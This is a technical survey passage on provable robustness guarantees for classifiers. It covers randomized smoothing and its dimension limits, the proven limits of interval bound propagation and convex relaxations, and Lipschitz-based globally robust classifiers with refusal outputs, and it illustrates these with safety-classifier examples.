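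To reduce the computation that sampling requires, Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a method that runs full smoothing only on images that a quicker substitute check rejects. It approved 72% of ImageNet images, slightly more than full smoothing alone, and used 829 model runs per image instead of 2,000. Like the check alone, the method limits wrongful approvals only on average. This average is over possible calibration sets as well as inputs, so the rate can be higher for a particular calibration set or class, such as harmful requests in a safety classifier.

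### Discarding noisy copies

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, prove that the usual formula can give false certificates when a system discards noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure and counts only the rest. If a system discards nine out of ten copies and label A wins 90% of those that remain, only 9% of all copies are both retained and labelled A. The derivation above applies to that 9%. The share of copies retained can change as the input moves, and the 90% figure doesn't account for this.

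In the simplest counterexample, the input is a single number and σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy copies below −1, which get label 0, and those above 1, which get label 1. At the input −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the votes from the copies that are kept, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. That radius is too large, because the two labels tie at 0, only 0.1 away.

The correction is to count the discarded copies in the total. In the nine-out-of-ten example, label A has 9% of all copies and the other label has 1%, so the valid radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.09) − Φ⁻¹(0.01)), or 0.49σ. Using only the surviving votes would have given 1.28σ. Khilji and colleagues also prove that a label's share of the surviving votes, if below 100%, cannot guarantee any positive radius without some knowledge of the filter. For example, the usual formula remains correct if the filter keeps a convex set of points.

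This mistake has affected released software. Khilji and colleagues found and verified label changes in AuditVotes, a published system with a confidence filter, within radii calculated from the votes that passed the filter.

### Radius and dimension

The formula for the ℓ2 radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), doesn't contain the number of dimensions d, so the radius stays the same for larger inputs if σ and p do. The ℓ∞ radius shrinks, because changing every value by c moves the input an ℓ2 distance of c√d. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the ℓ∞ radius falls from 0.021 for a CIFAR-10 image to 0.003 for a 224-by-224 colour image, which is less than one brightness step.

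Several groups asked in 2020 whether a different kind of noise could avoid this. Their results concern ℓp distance, the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the changes, which approaches ℓ∞ distance as p grows. (This p is unrelated to the vote share.) *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) covers a wide class of noise distributions in which every coordinate gets independent noise of the same kind. For p above 2, the largest ℓp radius they can certify falls at least as fast as d^−(1/2 − 1/p), which becomes 1/√d for ℓ∞. For p = 2 the exponent is zero, so this result does not limit ℓ2 certificates.

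Adding more noise can keep the ℓ∞ radius constant as images get larger. To certify an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 with 99% of the vote, Gaussian smoothing needs σ = 0.75 for images of CIFAR-10 size and σ = 5.2 for images of 224 by 224 pixels, although colour values run only from 0 to 1. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that this growth is unavoidable if the noise has to work for every base classifier. For ℓ∞, the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to the input dimension d in 99% of the pixels, and the paper concludes that the noise eventually drowns out the image.

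Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, call this indirect evidence, because large noise does not by itself prove that classification fails. Their own theorem covers any noise, even noise that depends on the input, provided the certificate uses only the vote share. It sets two conditions:

- Robustness: if a label has at least 1/2 + s of the vote at some input, it keeps at least half the vote at every input within ε, whatever the base classifier.
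- Accuracy: for any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier has vote shares at the two that differ by at least ℓ.

If s is small enough relative to ℓ, then ε is at most a constant times the smaller of 1 and d^−(1/2 − 1/p). The proof treats smoothing as a map from inputs to probability distributions and uses a known limit on how well such a map can preserve ℓp distances. Gaussian noise achieves this rate, so no other noise distribution can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

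Yang and colleagues describe the accuracy condition as very mild, since any base classifier may be used to tell the two inputs apart, but it is stricter than this suggests for ℓ∞ distance. Two images that differ by 1 in a single colour value are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so the noise must leave that one value distinguishable in an image of any size, even though a photograph classifier rarely depends on one value.

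Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. If we replace each pixel with a two-by-two block of identical pixels, averaging each block halves the noise. We can then double σ without losing accuracy, which doubles the ℓ2 radius and keeps the ℓ∞ radius the same. Real high-resolution images also contain new detail, so they tolerate less additional noise than this example suggests. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* that certified ℓ2 radii are in practice similar for datasets of small and large images, so the ℓ∞ radius shrinks as images get larger.

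For ℓ2 distance, Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, prove an upper bound for all noise that is continuous and symmetric about the origin. If p is again the vote share, the radius is less than

(5/√d) · ρ,

where ρ is the radius of a ball around the origin that contains a share p/(1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷) of the noise.

A poster by Wu and colleagues summarizes the result as a certified radius that scales as 1/√d. This is consistent with the formula of Cohen and colleagues because ρ also depends on d. Saremi and Srivastava (2020), in *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities*, explain that high-dimensional Gaussian noise lies close to a sphere of radius σ√d. The two factors of √d cancel, leaving a bound of about 5σ. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the bound is 2.57 in 3,072 dimensions and 2.51 in 150,528. The curve on the poster falls because Wu and colleagues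 set σ to 1/√d, so each pixel gets less noise as the image grows.

For Gaussian noise, the bound adds little to σΦ⁻¹(p). It is more informative for other symmetric noise, where it limits the radius to about 9% of ρ for a CIFAR-10 image and 1.3% for a 224-by-224 image, so the noise has to move the image much farther than any attack it protects against.

### Attempts to certify more

The theorem of Yang and colleagues does not rule out certificates that use more than the vote share. They mention an earlier algorithm that measures many more properties of the base classifier but takes about 100 times as long. Li and colleagues add one measurement, the vote share under a second noise distribution, which typically contains only the shorter noise vectors. In the usual derivation, the worst case is a half-space whose edge passes close to x, which would cause errors even with these shorter vectors.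 If sampling finds almost no such errors, that half-space is impossible and the certified radius can grow.

Li and colleagues prove that their method can certify an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d when the input dimension d is large enough, provided the base classifier makes essentially no errors on the shortest noise vectors, up to a fixed share of the noise. With σ = 0.5, this formula gives 3.9 for a 224-by-224 image but only 0.55 for a CIFAR-10 image. It exceeds the ordinary radius of 1.16 above about 13,500 dimensions.

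The condition is demanding because the base classifier must already be right almost everywhere in a large ball around the input. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5, the ball's radius is about 28, since the shorter half of the Gaussian noise extends almost that far. Sampling suggested that a well-trained ImageNet classifier may meet the condition for a significant share of inputs, but sampling cannot rule out very rare errors. The certificates are valid even if the condition fails, because the program calculates them from the two measured shares. In experiments with 100,000 copies, these certificates were consistently larger than ordinary ones.

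Changing the shape of a certified region can also enlarge it. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues observe that the region certified by standard smoothing can be arbitrarily small compared with the best possible region, even where the radius is nearly optimal. For a linear classifier, for example, the certified ball touches the decision boundary at one point, while the label is constant on the whole half-space. They enlarge the region by extending the certification method without changing the noise.

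Saremi and Srivastava remove noise from each noisy copy of the input before classifying it. They prove that this can increase a linear classifier's certified radius beyond the original distance to the boundary, but in their Gaussian example the increase comes from moving the boundary. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, σ is 1, and the classifier labels everything above 2 harmful. The best denoiser halves every noisy value, which moves the smoothed classifier's boundary to 4. The radius at 0 rises from 2 to 4, but the smoothed classifier no longer labels inputs between 2 and 4 harmful. Denoising did increase certified accuracy considerably on handwritten digits, so the method can still help on real data.

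*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), a survey, describes another approach, which is to reduce the number of dimensions before smoothing. These methods assume that the data lie near a low-dimensional surface. Changes in the discarded directions then don't affect the classifier's output, however large they are, so a harmful input that differs from a harmless one only in those directions gets the same label.

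Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, keep all the pixels but divide them between two smaller images. A separate base classifier votes on noisy copies of each, and the system adds up the two sets of vote shares. If the top label has shares p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

(σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

To change the label, an attacker has to alter the two images by distances that add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The combined ℓ2 change is smallest when the attacker alters both images equally, and it then equals this sum divided by √2.

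If both vote shares are 99% and σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.64 instead of 1.16. But each classifier sees only part of the image, so its vote may be less clear. A 95% vote on both smaller images gives the same radius as a 99% vote on the full image. Xia and colleagues describe their upper bound as falling more slowly with dimension, in proportion to 1/√m + 1/√n for smaller images with m and n values. With equal halves (m = n = d/2), this sum is 2√2/√d, so the bound improves by a constant factor but still falls in proportion to 1/√d.

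*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses the use of one noise level for all inputs. Varying the noise level is not enough to avoid the limit of Yang and colleagues, because that limit already covers noise that depends on the input.

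## Proven limits of interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) certifies robustness by passing lower and upper bounds through the network once. The resulting proof holds with certainty, whereas randomized smoothing needs thousands of model runs per certificate and leaves a small probability of error. However, IBP's bounds can be much wider than the true range of the output, and several theorems establish how much of this looseness is unavoidable.

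### How intervals lose information

The networks in this section use the activation function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. IBP needs only a few rules:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- −[a, b] = [−b, −a]
- k · [a, b] = [ka, kb] for k ≥ 0
- ReLU([a, b]) = [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)]

Each rule is exact for a single operation, but errors arise when two numbers in the network depend on each other. For example, a tiny network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) outputs zero for every x. If x lies between 0 and 1, so does each copy of ReLU(x), and IBP computes the output range as [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. The output could reach 1 only if the first copy were 1 and the second 0, which would require x to be 1 and 0 at once. IBP records the range of each copy but not that the copies are always equal.

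Adding 0.3 to this output gives a classifier whose score is always 0.3. If a positive score means "acceptable", the classifier is robust at every input and every radius. But for x in [0, 1], IBP returns [−0.7, 1.3], which includes negative scores, so it cannot certify robustness there. For x in [0, w], IBP's bounds are off by w in each direction, so it certifies only intervals narrower than 0.3.

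The error also depends on how a network computes its function. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) shows two networks that compute the same function, where interval bounds are tight enough for only one of them. For example, 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) both equal 1 below x = 0, fall in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and stay there. For x in [0, 2], IBP returns [−1, 2] for the first and the exact range [0, 1] for the second, because the outer ReLU cuts off the negative part. A proof that interval bounds cannot be tight enough for a function must therefore rule out every network that computes it.

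### Three points that defeat every network

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove a theorem of this kind for a dataset of three numbers. The points −2 and 2 have a negative label, and 0 has a positive one. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust at all three for every radius below 1. One that achieves this labels x by the sign of

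f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which is 1 − |x|. Its decision boundary consists of −1 and 1, exactly halfway between the data points.

By the theorem, for any feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, there is some radius below 1 at which the IBP proof fails for at least one of the three points. For the network above, if x lies in [−ε, ε], then ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, ε], so IBP's lower bound is 1 − 2ε, while the true minimum is 1 − ε. The certified radius at 0 is therefore half the true distance to the boundary.

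The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose IBP certifies some network at all three points for every radius below 1. Its output is then positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside. Since the output is continuous, it must be zero at both −1 and 1.
2. Mirman and colleagues prove a general result about ReLU networks with one input. If the output has the same value v at two different inputs, then some smaller interval, with both ends strictly between those inputs, already has an IBP result that contains v.
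3. Applied to −1 and 1 with v = 0, this gives an interval strictly inside (−1, 1) whose result contains zero. Widening an interval never removes values from the result, so the result for [−ε, ε] also contains zero for some ε below 1.
4. A result that contains zero does not prove a positive label, which contradicts the assumption.

The function 1 − |x| illustrates why step 2 holds. The pair (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) is (0, 1) at x = −1 and (1, 0) at x = 1. Both pairs add up to 1, which makes the output zero. Their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), also adds up to 1, but no input produces it because one of the two values is always zero. IBP still allows it for x in [−0.5, 0.5], because it allows every combination of values within the two ranges. IBP's lower bound therefore reaches zero at a radius of 0.5, half the true radius.

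For other networks, Mirman and colleagues use induction over the elementary operations. If two different inputs lead to the same output, some operation must have mapped their different intermediate values to the same value. When that operation is an addition, the midpoint argument gives a point strictly inside the box of intermediate values. They then use a second lemma to work backwards through the earlier operations and find a strictly smaller interval of inputs whose IBP result contains that point.

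The journal version, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2022), *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness*, makes the broader claim that intervals cannot be precise everywhere for a non-invertible function, which is too strong if taken literally. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, prove that some ReLU network gives exact interval bounds for any piecewise linear function of one number that never changes direction, even if it has flat stretches and so is not invertible. The difficulty arises when the output leaves a value and later returns to it. A safety classifier has this problem if it labels a middle range of one number harmful and both sides acceptable, but not if it uses a single threshold.

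These limits also depend on the activation function. If the network can compute |x| in one operation, intervals bound 1 − |x| exactly. In preliminary experiments by Mirman and colleagues, however, such activations did not make networks easier to train or certify.

### Stopping short of the boundary

Two years before the three-point theorem, Baader and colleagues proved an apparently opposite result. They showed that for every continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and every tolerance δ > 0, some ReLU network has interval bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends this to most common activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh.

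Both results are correct, and the three-point dataset shows how they fit together. Let

s(x; a, b) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x − a)/(b − a)).

This function is 0 up to a, rises in a straight line to 1 at b, and stays at 1. A classifier can combine two such steps:

f(x) = s(x; −1.1, −0.9) − s(x; 0.9, 1.1) − 0.5.

For x between −0.9 and 0.9, the first step is 1 and the second is 0, so the score is 0.5. IBP computes this value exactly because each step is constant there, so its interval is a single number. The score is −0.5 for x below −1.1 or above 1.1, and IBP computes this exactly too. IBP therefore certifies all three points at radius 0.9.

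Steeper steps allow a larger radius. For a radius of 0.99, each step has to rise within a distance of 0.02, which means a slope of 50. Only a vertical step would permit every radius below 1, and a ReLU network cannot produce one because its output is continuous.

Wang and colleagues state the general condition. If a continuous score is robust at radius ε at every data point and stays at least a fixed distance from the threshold throughout the surrounding balls, then there is a network that gives the data points the same labels and that IBP certifies at radius ε. For 1 − |x| and a radius of 0.9, the distance from the threshold is 0.1, so any tolerance below 0.1 suffices. That distance falls to zero as the radius approaches 1, so no single positive tolerance works for every radius below 1.

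### Why depth matters

The step function above needs two hidden layers. With only one, IBP can fail at radii much smaller than the distance to the decision boundary. Mirman and colleagues consider points at 2, 4, 6 and so on with alternating labels, and networks that output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. They prove that if there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, IBP cannot certify all of them at radius α for any such network with one hidden layer. This threshold is 9 points for a radius of 0.5, 25 for 0.1 and 205 for 0.01, although the boundary can be at distance 1 from every point.

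This happens because IBP adds the sizes of the neurons' slopes, even though most of these slopes cancel in the actual score. With 25 points, the score has to reverse direction 23 times, and its slope must change by at least 2 each time, or 46 in total. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron changes the slope at only one place and stays active from there to one end of the line. At one of the two outermost points, the sizes of the active neurons' slopes therefore add up to at least about 23. A radius of 0.1 then widens IBP's result by about 2.3 in each direction, while the score itself is only 1 or −1.

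Mirman and colleagues also prove that, for any such dataset, there is a one-hidden-layer network that is robust at every radius below 1, but IBP cannot certify it. A network with two hidden layers can have a step between each pair of neighbouring points. Each step is constant near the data points, so no error accumulates, and IBP can certify any number of points at any chosen radius below 1.

### The size of the networks that intervals can certify

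In their general construction, Baader and colleagues cut the function's range into thin slices and build each slice from local bumps on a grid. A final clipping step keeps each slice's interval within the slice's height, and at most four slices contribute error.

Such networks are far too large for images. Even a grid with two cells per colour value has 2^3072, or about 10^925, cells for a CIFAR-10 image. Wang and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient general method can turn a network into one whose interval bounds are accurate to a tolerance below one half (for outputs between 0 and 1), even if the original network is already robust. A tolerance of one half or more is trivial to meet, since 0.5 can serve as both limits for any network.

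Mirman and colleagues suggest that their theorems explain why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 had stalled at about 60%, while ordinary accuracy exceeded 95%. The three-point theorem seems unlikely to be the main reason, because it applies only when certificates must reach the midpoint between differently labelled points. In the datasets that *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured, differently labelled images were at least three attack radii apart, so a certificate at the usual radius covers at most two thirds of the distance to the midpoint. The one-hidden-layer theorem applies at such radii but doesn't cover deeper networks.

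Training is a more plausible explanation. According to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, training with interval bounds restricts a network so strongly that its ordinary accuracy drops severely. Tighter bounds would restrict it less, but earlier work found them harder to optimize, and they gave worse results in practice. The existence theorems do not establish whether training can find a suitable network.

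### Tighter relaxations

IBP is the simplest of a family of methods called convex relaxations. A convex relaxation replaces the exact relation between a neuron's input and output with a convex region that contains it. A linear program then finds the smallest and largest network output that the regions allow. If a ReLU's input v can range from l < 0 to u > 0, the smallest convex region for its output y is a triangle:

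y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

This triangle relaxation is the tightest method that treats each ReLU separately. It also tracks sums and differences exactly, which IBP does not. A multi-neuron relaxation goes further by finding one convex region for several ReLUs together.

| Network | Inputs | True range | Intervals | Triangle | Multi-neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) | x in [0, 1] | 0 | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
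| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) | x in [−1, 1] | 0 | −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | x in [−0.9, 0.9] | 0.1 to 1 | −0.8 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| y + ReLU(x − y) | x and y in [0, 1] | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 1 |

The triangle relaxation certifies the three-point classifier (third row) at every radius below 1, so the three-point theorem is specific to interval bound propagation.

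The last network computes max(x, y), and the triangle relaxation gives inexact bounds for it on at least one box. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* proves that the same is true of every finite ReLU network that computes this function. The proof focuses on the line x = y, where the maximum switches between x and y.

1. A finite network has finitely many linear pieces. Some point on the line therefore has a small neighbourhood in which each ReLU either never switches on or off, or switches exactly on the line.
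2. Within this neighbourhood, one can replace the whole network with a linear function plus a multiple of ReLU(x − y), without loosening the triangle bounds.
3. The only function of this form that equals the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y).
4. After rescaling the neighbourhood to the unit square, the triangle relaxation gives an upper limit of 1.5 for this function, but the true maximum is 1.

A safety system may well compute a maximum, for example by blocking an input if the higher of two detector scores exceeds 1.2. If both scores stay between 0 and 1 for all the inputs in question, the system never blocks these inputs, but neither intervals nor triangles can prove this from the combined score. Checking each detector separately easily solves the problem here. In general, the error is half the side length of the box, so it is small on small boxes.

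### The barrier for multi-neuron relaxations

Treating neurons jointly solves the problem with max(x, y), but Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that multi-neuron relaxations also have a limit. They consider the tightest relaxation that handles a whole layer at once, and a network with one input x between −1 and 1.

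The first part of the network computes the pair (ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(x)). As x increases, this pair moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). A convex region that contains this bent path must also contain the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), including the point (1, 0.5), which no input produces. The second part of the network computes |u − 1| + |v − 0.5| from (u, v). This is at least 0.5 everywhere on the path but zero at (1, 0.5). The relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of zero or less, while the true minimum is 0.5. Multiplying the output by a large enough constant makes this error arbitrarily large.

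A relaxation could also handle several layers together. Mao and colleagues prove that this does not help if the relaxation handles only a fixed fraction of the layers together, even 99%. They checked all their proofs in Lean. One can separate the two parts of the network with layers that pass their input on unchanged, adding enough of them that no group handled together includes layers from both parts. The example is artificial, because a program could remove these useless layers before verification. The theorem shows that every such relaxation does badly on some networks, but it doesn't measure the error on networks that people train in practice.

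One way to get exact bounds is to add neurons to the network. If m and n are the true minimum and maximum of the output z on a given region, one can append

m + ReLU(z − m) − ReLU(z − n).

This leaves every true output unchanged and cuts off all other values. Mao and colleagues prove that the layer-by-layer relaxation then returns exactly m and n. They acknowledge that the method isn't practical, because it requires knowing the exact bounds in advance.

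They also present this as an advantage over single-neuron relaxations, but the comparison is uneven because the added neurons give exact bounds on one region, while the theorem about max(x, y) requires exact bounds on every box. On the single box where x and y lie between 0 and 1, even interval bounds are exact for the network 1 − ReLU(1 − y − ReLU(x − y)), which computes the maximum there. The real advantage of treating neurons jointly is that it gives exact bounds for y + ReLU(x − y) on every box.

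### The cost of splitting the domain

The other way to get exact bounds is to split the input set into pieces, bound the output on each and combine the results. For the three-point classifier, a single cut at x = 0 is enough, because on each side one of the two ReLUs is always zero and interval bounds are exact. The three-point theorem therefore limits what IBP can prove in one pass, but two passes give exact bounds for this network.

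Splitting helps less with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). Cutting [0, 1] into k equal pieces reduces the interval error to 1/k but never to zero, so an error of 0.01 requires 100 pieces. With many inputs the number of pieces multiplies, which rules this method out for whole images.

Most exact verifiers instead split the problem into pieces by whether a ReLU is on or off. Once no ReLU in a piece can switch, the network is linear there and the triangle relaxation is exact. Splitting on a ReLU can double the number of pieces, so 30 ReLUs that might switch can require about a billion pieces.

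Mao and colleagues show that this worst case can occur in a simple network that computes the maximum of d numbers by repeated comparison. Splitting with a single-neuron relaxation requires 2^(d − 1) pieces, which is about a billion for d = 31. The layer-by-layer relaxation needs no splitting for this network, and the number of constraints it adds grows in proportion to d.

The layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on a piece of the input space if the piece and its image after every layer are convex. In the worst case, it needs no more pieces than a single-neuron relaxation under their stopping rules. But finding the joint convex region for a large layer takes a lot of computation, so using fewer pieces does not always save time.

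### How much of the gap comes from the proof method

One can separate the two sources of the gap exactly for the classifier 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Suppose inputs range from −3 to 3 and the operator requires a radius of 0.6.

| Inputs | Share of the range | Robust at radius 0.6? | Certified by intervals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| below 0.4 | 13% | yes | no |
| \|x\| between 0.4 and 1.6 | 40% | no | no |
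| \|x\| above 1.6 | 47% | yes | yes |

The gap covers 53% of the range. The middle 13% comes entirely from the proof method, and the triangle relaxation or a cut at zero would certify it. The other 40% is in the gap because the classifier is not robust at those inputs.

At a radius of 0.4, interval bound propagation certifies every input where this classifier is robust, so the gap comes only from the classifier. Interval bound propagation adds to the gap only above a radius of 0.5, where the interval it computes for the input 0 first includes zero.

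For a large network, nobody knows exactly how many certification failures are due to the classifier and how many to the method. An attack that changes the label within the radius proves that the classifier is not robust at that input, while a proof by a tighter method shows that the original method was too imprecise. Many inputs have neither a successful attack nor a proof. Mirman and colleagues note that for ordinarily trained networks, only a small percentage of the images that resist attack are verifiable. Some of the rest may be robust, and others may have a nearby change of label that the attack missed. A safety classifier that refuses every uncertified input refuses both kinds.

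## Guarantees that hold over the whole input space

Refusing uncertified inputs can support a guarantee that the classifier never gives different labels to two inputs that lie close together. This guarantee covers every possible input, including photographs, static and deliberate attacks, which no list of certificates can do. Its value depends on which inputs the classifier refuses.

### A margin of refusals

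Leino and colleagues call a classifier globally robust at radius ε if any two inputs at most ε apart get the same label, unless the classifier refuses to label at least one of them (output ⊥). An attacker who changes a harmful input by at most ε can then turn the label "harmful" into a refusal, but never into "acceptable". The operator therefore has to block refused inputs too, or the attacker gains as much from a refusal as from a wrong label.

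They build such a classifier from an ordinary network that computes a score y_i for each class i. Let K_i be a Lipschitz constant of that score, valid over the whole input space, and let j be the class with the highest score at x. The refusal output gets a score of its own:

y_⊥ = the largest value of y_i + (K_i + K_j) · ε over all classes i other than j.

The classifier returns j only if y_j is above y_⊥, and otherwise returns ⊥. The formula comes from the worst case:

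1. Moving x by at most ε raises y_i by at most K_i · ε and lowers y_j by at most K_j · ε.
2. Class i can therefore catch up with j only if y_i + (K_i + K_j) · ε is at least y_j.
3. If y_j is above y_⊥, no class can catch up, and every input within ε of x gets label j from the original network.

By their Theorem 1, if the classifier outputs any label other than ⊥, that label is the original network's, and the original network is locally robust at radius ε at that input. By Theorem 2, a classifier built with ε/2 is globally robust at ε. This follows from the same midpoint argument that shows certified inputs with different labels are separated.

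Suppose each input is a number x between 0 and 1, the harmful score is 3x and the acceptable score is x + 1. The scores are equal at x = 0.5. Their Lipschitz constants are 3 and 1, so with ε = 0.05 the ⊥ score is the lower score plus 0.05 × (3 + 1) = 0.2. Leino and colleagues give a tighter version that uses the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the scores. The difference is 2x − 1, so its constant is 2 and the ⊥ score is the lower score plus 0.05 × 2 = 0.1.

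| x | Harmful score | Acceptable score | ⊥ score, separate constants | Output | ⊥ score, tighter version | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.80 | acceptable | 0.70 | acceptable |
| 0.42 | 1.26 | 1.42 | 1.46 | ⊥ | 1.36 | acceptable |
| 0.48 | 1.44 | 1.48 | 1.64 | ⊥ | 1.54 | ⊥ |
| 0.58 | 1.74 | 1.58 | 1.78 | ⊥ | 1.68 | harmful |
| 0.70 | 2.10 | 1.70 | 1.90 | harmful | 1.80 | harmful |

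The tighter version refuses inputs from 0.45 to 0.55, and any two inputs with different labels are more than 0.1 apart, as Theorem 2 requires. The version with separate constants refuses inputs from 0.4 to 0.6. The extra refusals are unnecessary because the network is robust at radius 0.05 at those inputs.

Certified regions cannot fill a connected space because every point would then need a ball with a single label. Inputs that the classifier refuses to label don't need such a ball. They form a band between the labels, and a point at the edge of the band may have labelled inputs arbitrarily close to it. The proof also doesn't have to list regions, because a Lipschitz constant limits the change in score between every pair of inputs. One inequality therefore covers the whole space, whereas covering the space of CIFAR-10 images with balls would take more than 10^4390 of them.

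A globally robust classifier can still assign a class to an unfamiliar input instead of refusing it. In training, Leino and colleagues treat ⊥ as an extra class that is never correct, which discourages refusals on the training data. They hope refusals will then occur only away from that data. But the classifier refuses an input only if its class scores are close, and an image of static or a strange prompt can produce scores that are far apart.

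### How tight the constant can be

A Lipschitz constant for the whole space could be much larger than necessary near any particular input. Theorem 3 shows that this need not reduce what can be certified on a finite set of points. If local constants certify a two-label classifier at every point in the set, there is another classifier that gives those points the same labels and can be certified at the same radius with one global constant.

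The new classifier gives each input the label of the nearest point in the set, and its score is the input's distance to the decision boundary, divided by ε. This score changes by at most 1/ε per unit of distance everywhere. Points in the set with different labels are more than 2ε apart, so each is more than ε from the boundary and has a score above 1, which is enough for a certificate. The theorem doesn't cover accuracy on new inputs, and training may not find such a classifier.

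For the three points −2, 0 and 2 from the previous section, the construction gives a multiple of 1 − |x|. The Lipschitz constant of 1 − |x| is 1, so the method certifies all three points at every radius below 1. Interval bounds cannot do this for any ReLU network.

However, this result requires the exact constant, which is hard to compute for a large network, so Leino and colleagues multiply the constants of the layers instead. For the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), each of the two linear layers has the constant √2, so the product is 2 and the certified radius at 0 falls to 0.5, the same as with interval bounds. How much the radius shrinks depends on the activation function. A network with MinMax, which sorts numbers in pairs instead of replacing negative ones with zero, can compute the same function, 1 − |x|, with a product of exactly 1. Leino and colleagues got their best results with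 MinMax.

Without special training, the product is too large to be useful. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was about ten million, and the method could not certify any test image at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141. Training with the ⊥ score reduced the product to 15.8, and the network classified 58.4% of the images correctly with a certificate. Accuracy without requiring a certificate fell from 85.7% to 77.0%. Certifying all 10,000 images took 0.4 seconds, compared with more than ten hours for randomized smoothing.

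### Corners in the decision boundary

ReLU and MinMax networks have a further limitation even if the Lipschitz constant is exact. They are piecewise linear, so the score is linear on each of many flat-sided regions. Leino observes in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) that the inputs at distance ε from a corner of the decision boundary form a curve. The edge of the certified area is a level set of the score, so in a piecewise-linear network it consists of flat pieces and cannot follow that curve.

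Suppose a system takes d detector scores as its input and blocks the input if any score is positive. The combined score is the largest of the d scores and has Lipschitz constant 1. If all d scores are between 0 and ε, the combined score is at most ε, so the system cannot certify the input at radius ε. But the nearest acceptable input has all d scores at zero, and its distance is the square root of the sum of the squares of the original scores. If that distance is more than ε, the refusal to certify is unnecessary.

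| Number of detectors, d | Refused inputs in this cube that really are within ε of the boundary | Refused although robust |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 21% |
| 3 | 52% | 48% |
| 5 | 16% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 99.75% |

With 100 detectors, an input can be almost ten times as far from the boundary as required and still get ⊥. These errors are conservative, since every certificate the method issues is valid.

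Leino proves that no certification method whose certified area always has flat sides can be exact for every boundary that piecewise-linear networks can produce. If the developer may choose any Lipschitz function as the score, the same simple method can be exact for any boundary. In the detector example, the developer would replace the largest number with the true distance to the boundary. A piecewise-linear network can approximate that curved function with enough neurons, so it uses part of its capacity to make certificates tight. Leino suggests smooth activation functions as a better solution.

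### Guarantees above a confidence level

A confidence threshold can replace an explicit refusal output. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) defines the confidence in a class as its score minus the highest score of any other class. A classifier is δ-globally robust for a class if no permitted change alters the label of any input that the classifier assigns to that class with confidence of at least δ. In the example with scores 3x and x + 1, the confidence in "harmful" is 2x − 1. Changing x by 0.1 lowers this confidence by at most 0.2, so inputs with confidence above 0.2 keep their label.

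Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compute the smallest δ for which the property holds. Their program, VHAGaR, represents two copies of the network in one optimization problem. The first copy receives an arbitrary input x, and the second receives a changed version of x. The solver searches for the highest confidence in the first copy at which the second copy still gives a different label. It has to determine whether each ReLU in each copy is on or off, which makes the problem very large. To speed up the search, VHAGaR works out how neurons in the two copies depend on each other and attacks thousands of inputs together to find failures where the first copy's confidence is high.

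If the solver stops early, it returns a lower and an upper bound on δ. The lower bound corresponds to a real input whose label changes (up to a small numerical tolerance), and the upper bound is proved. The table gives averages over pairs of classes, as percentages of the highest confidence the network can give any input. The time limit was three hours.

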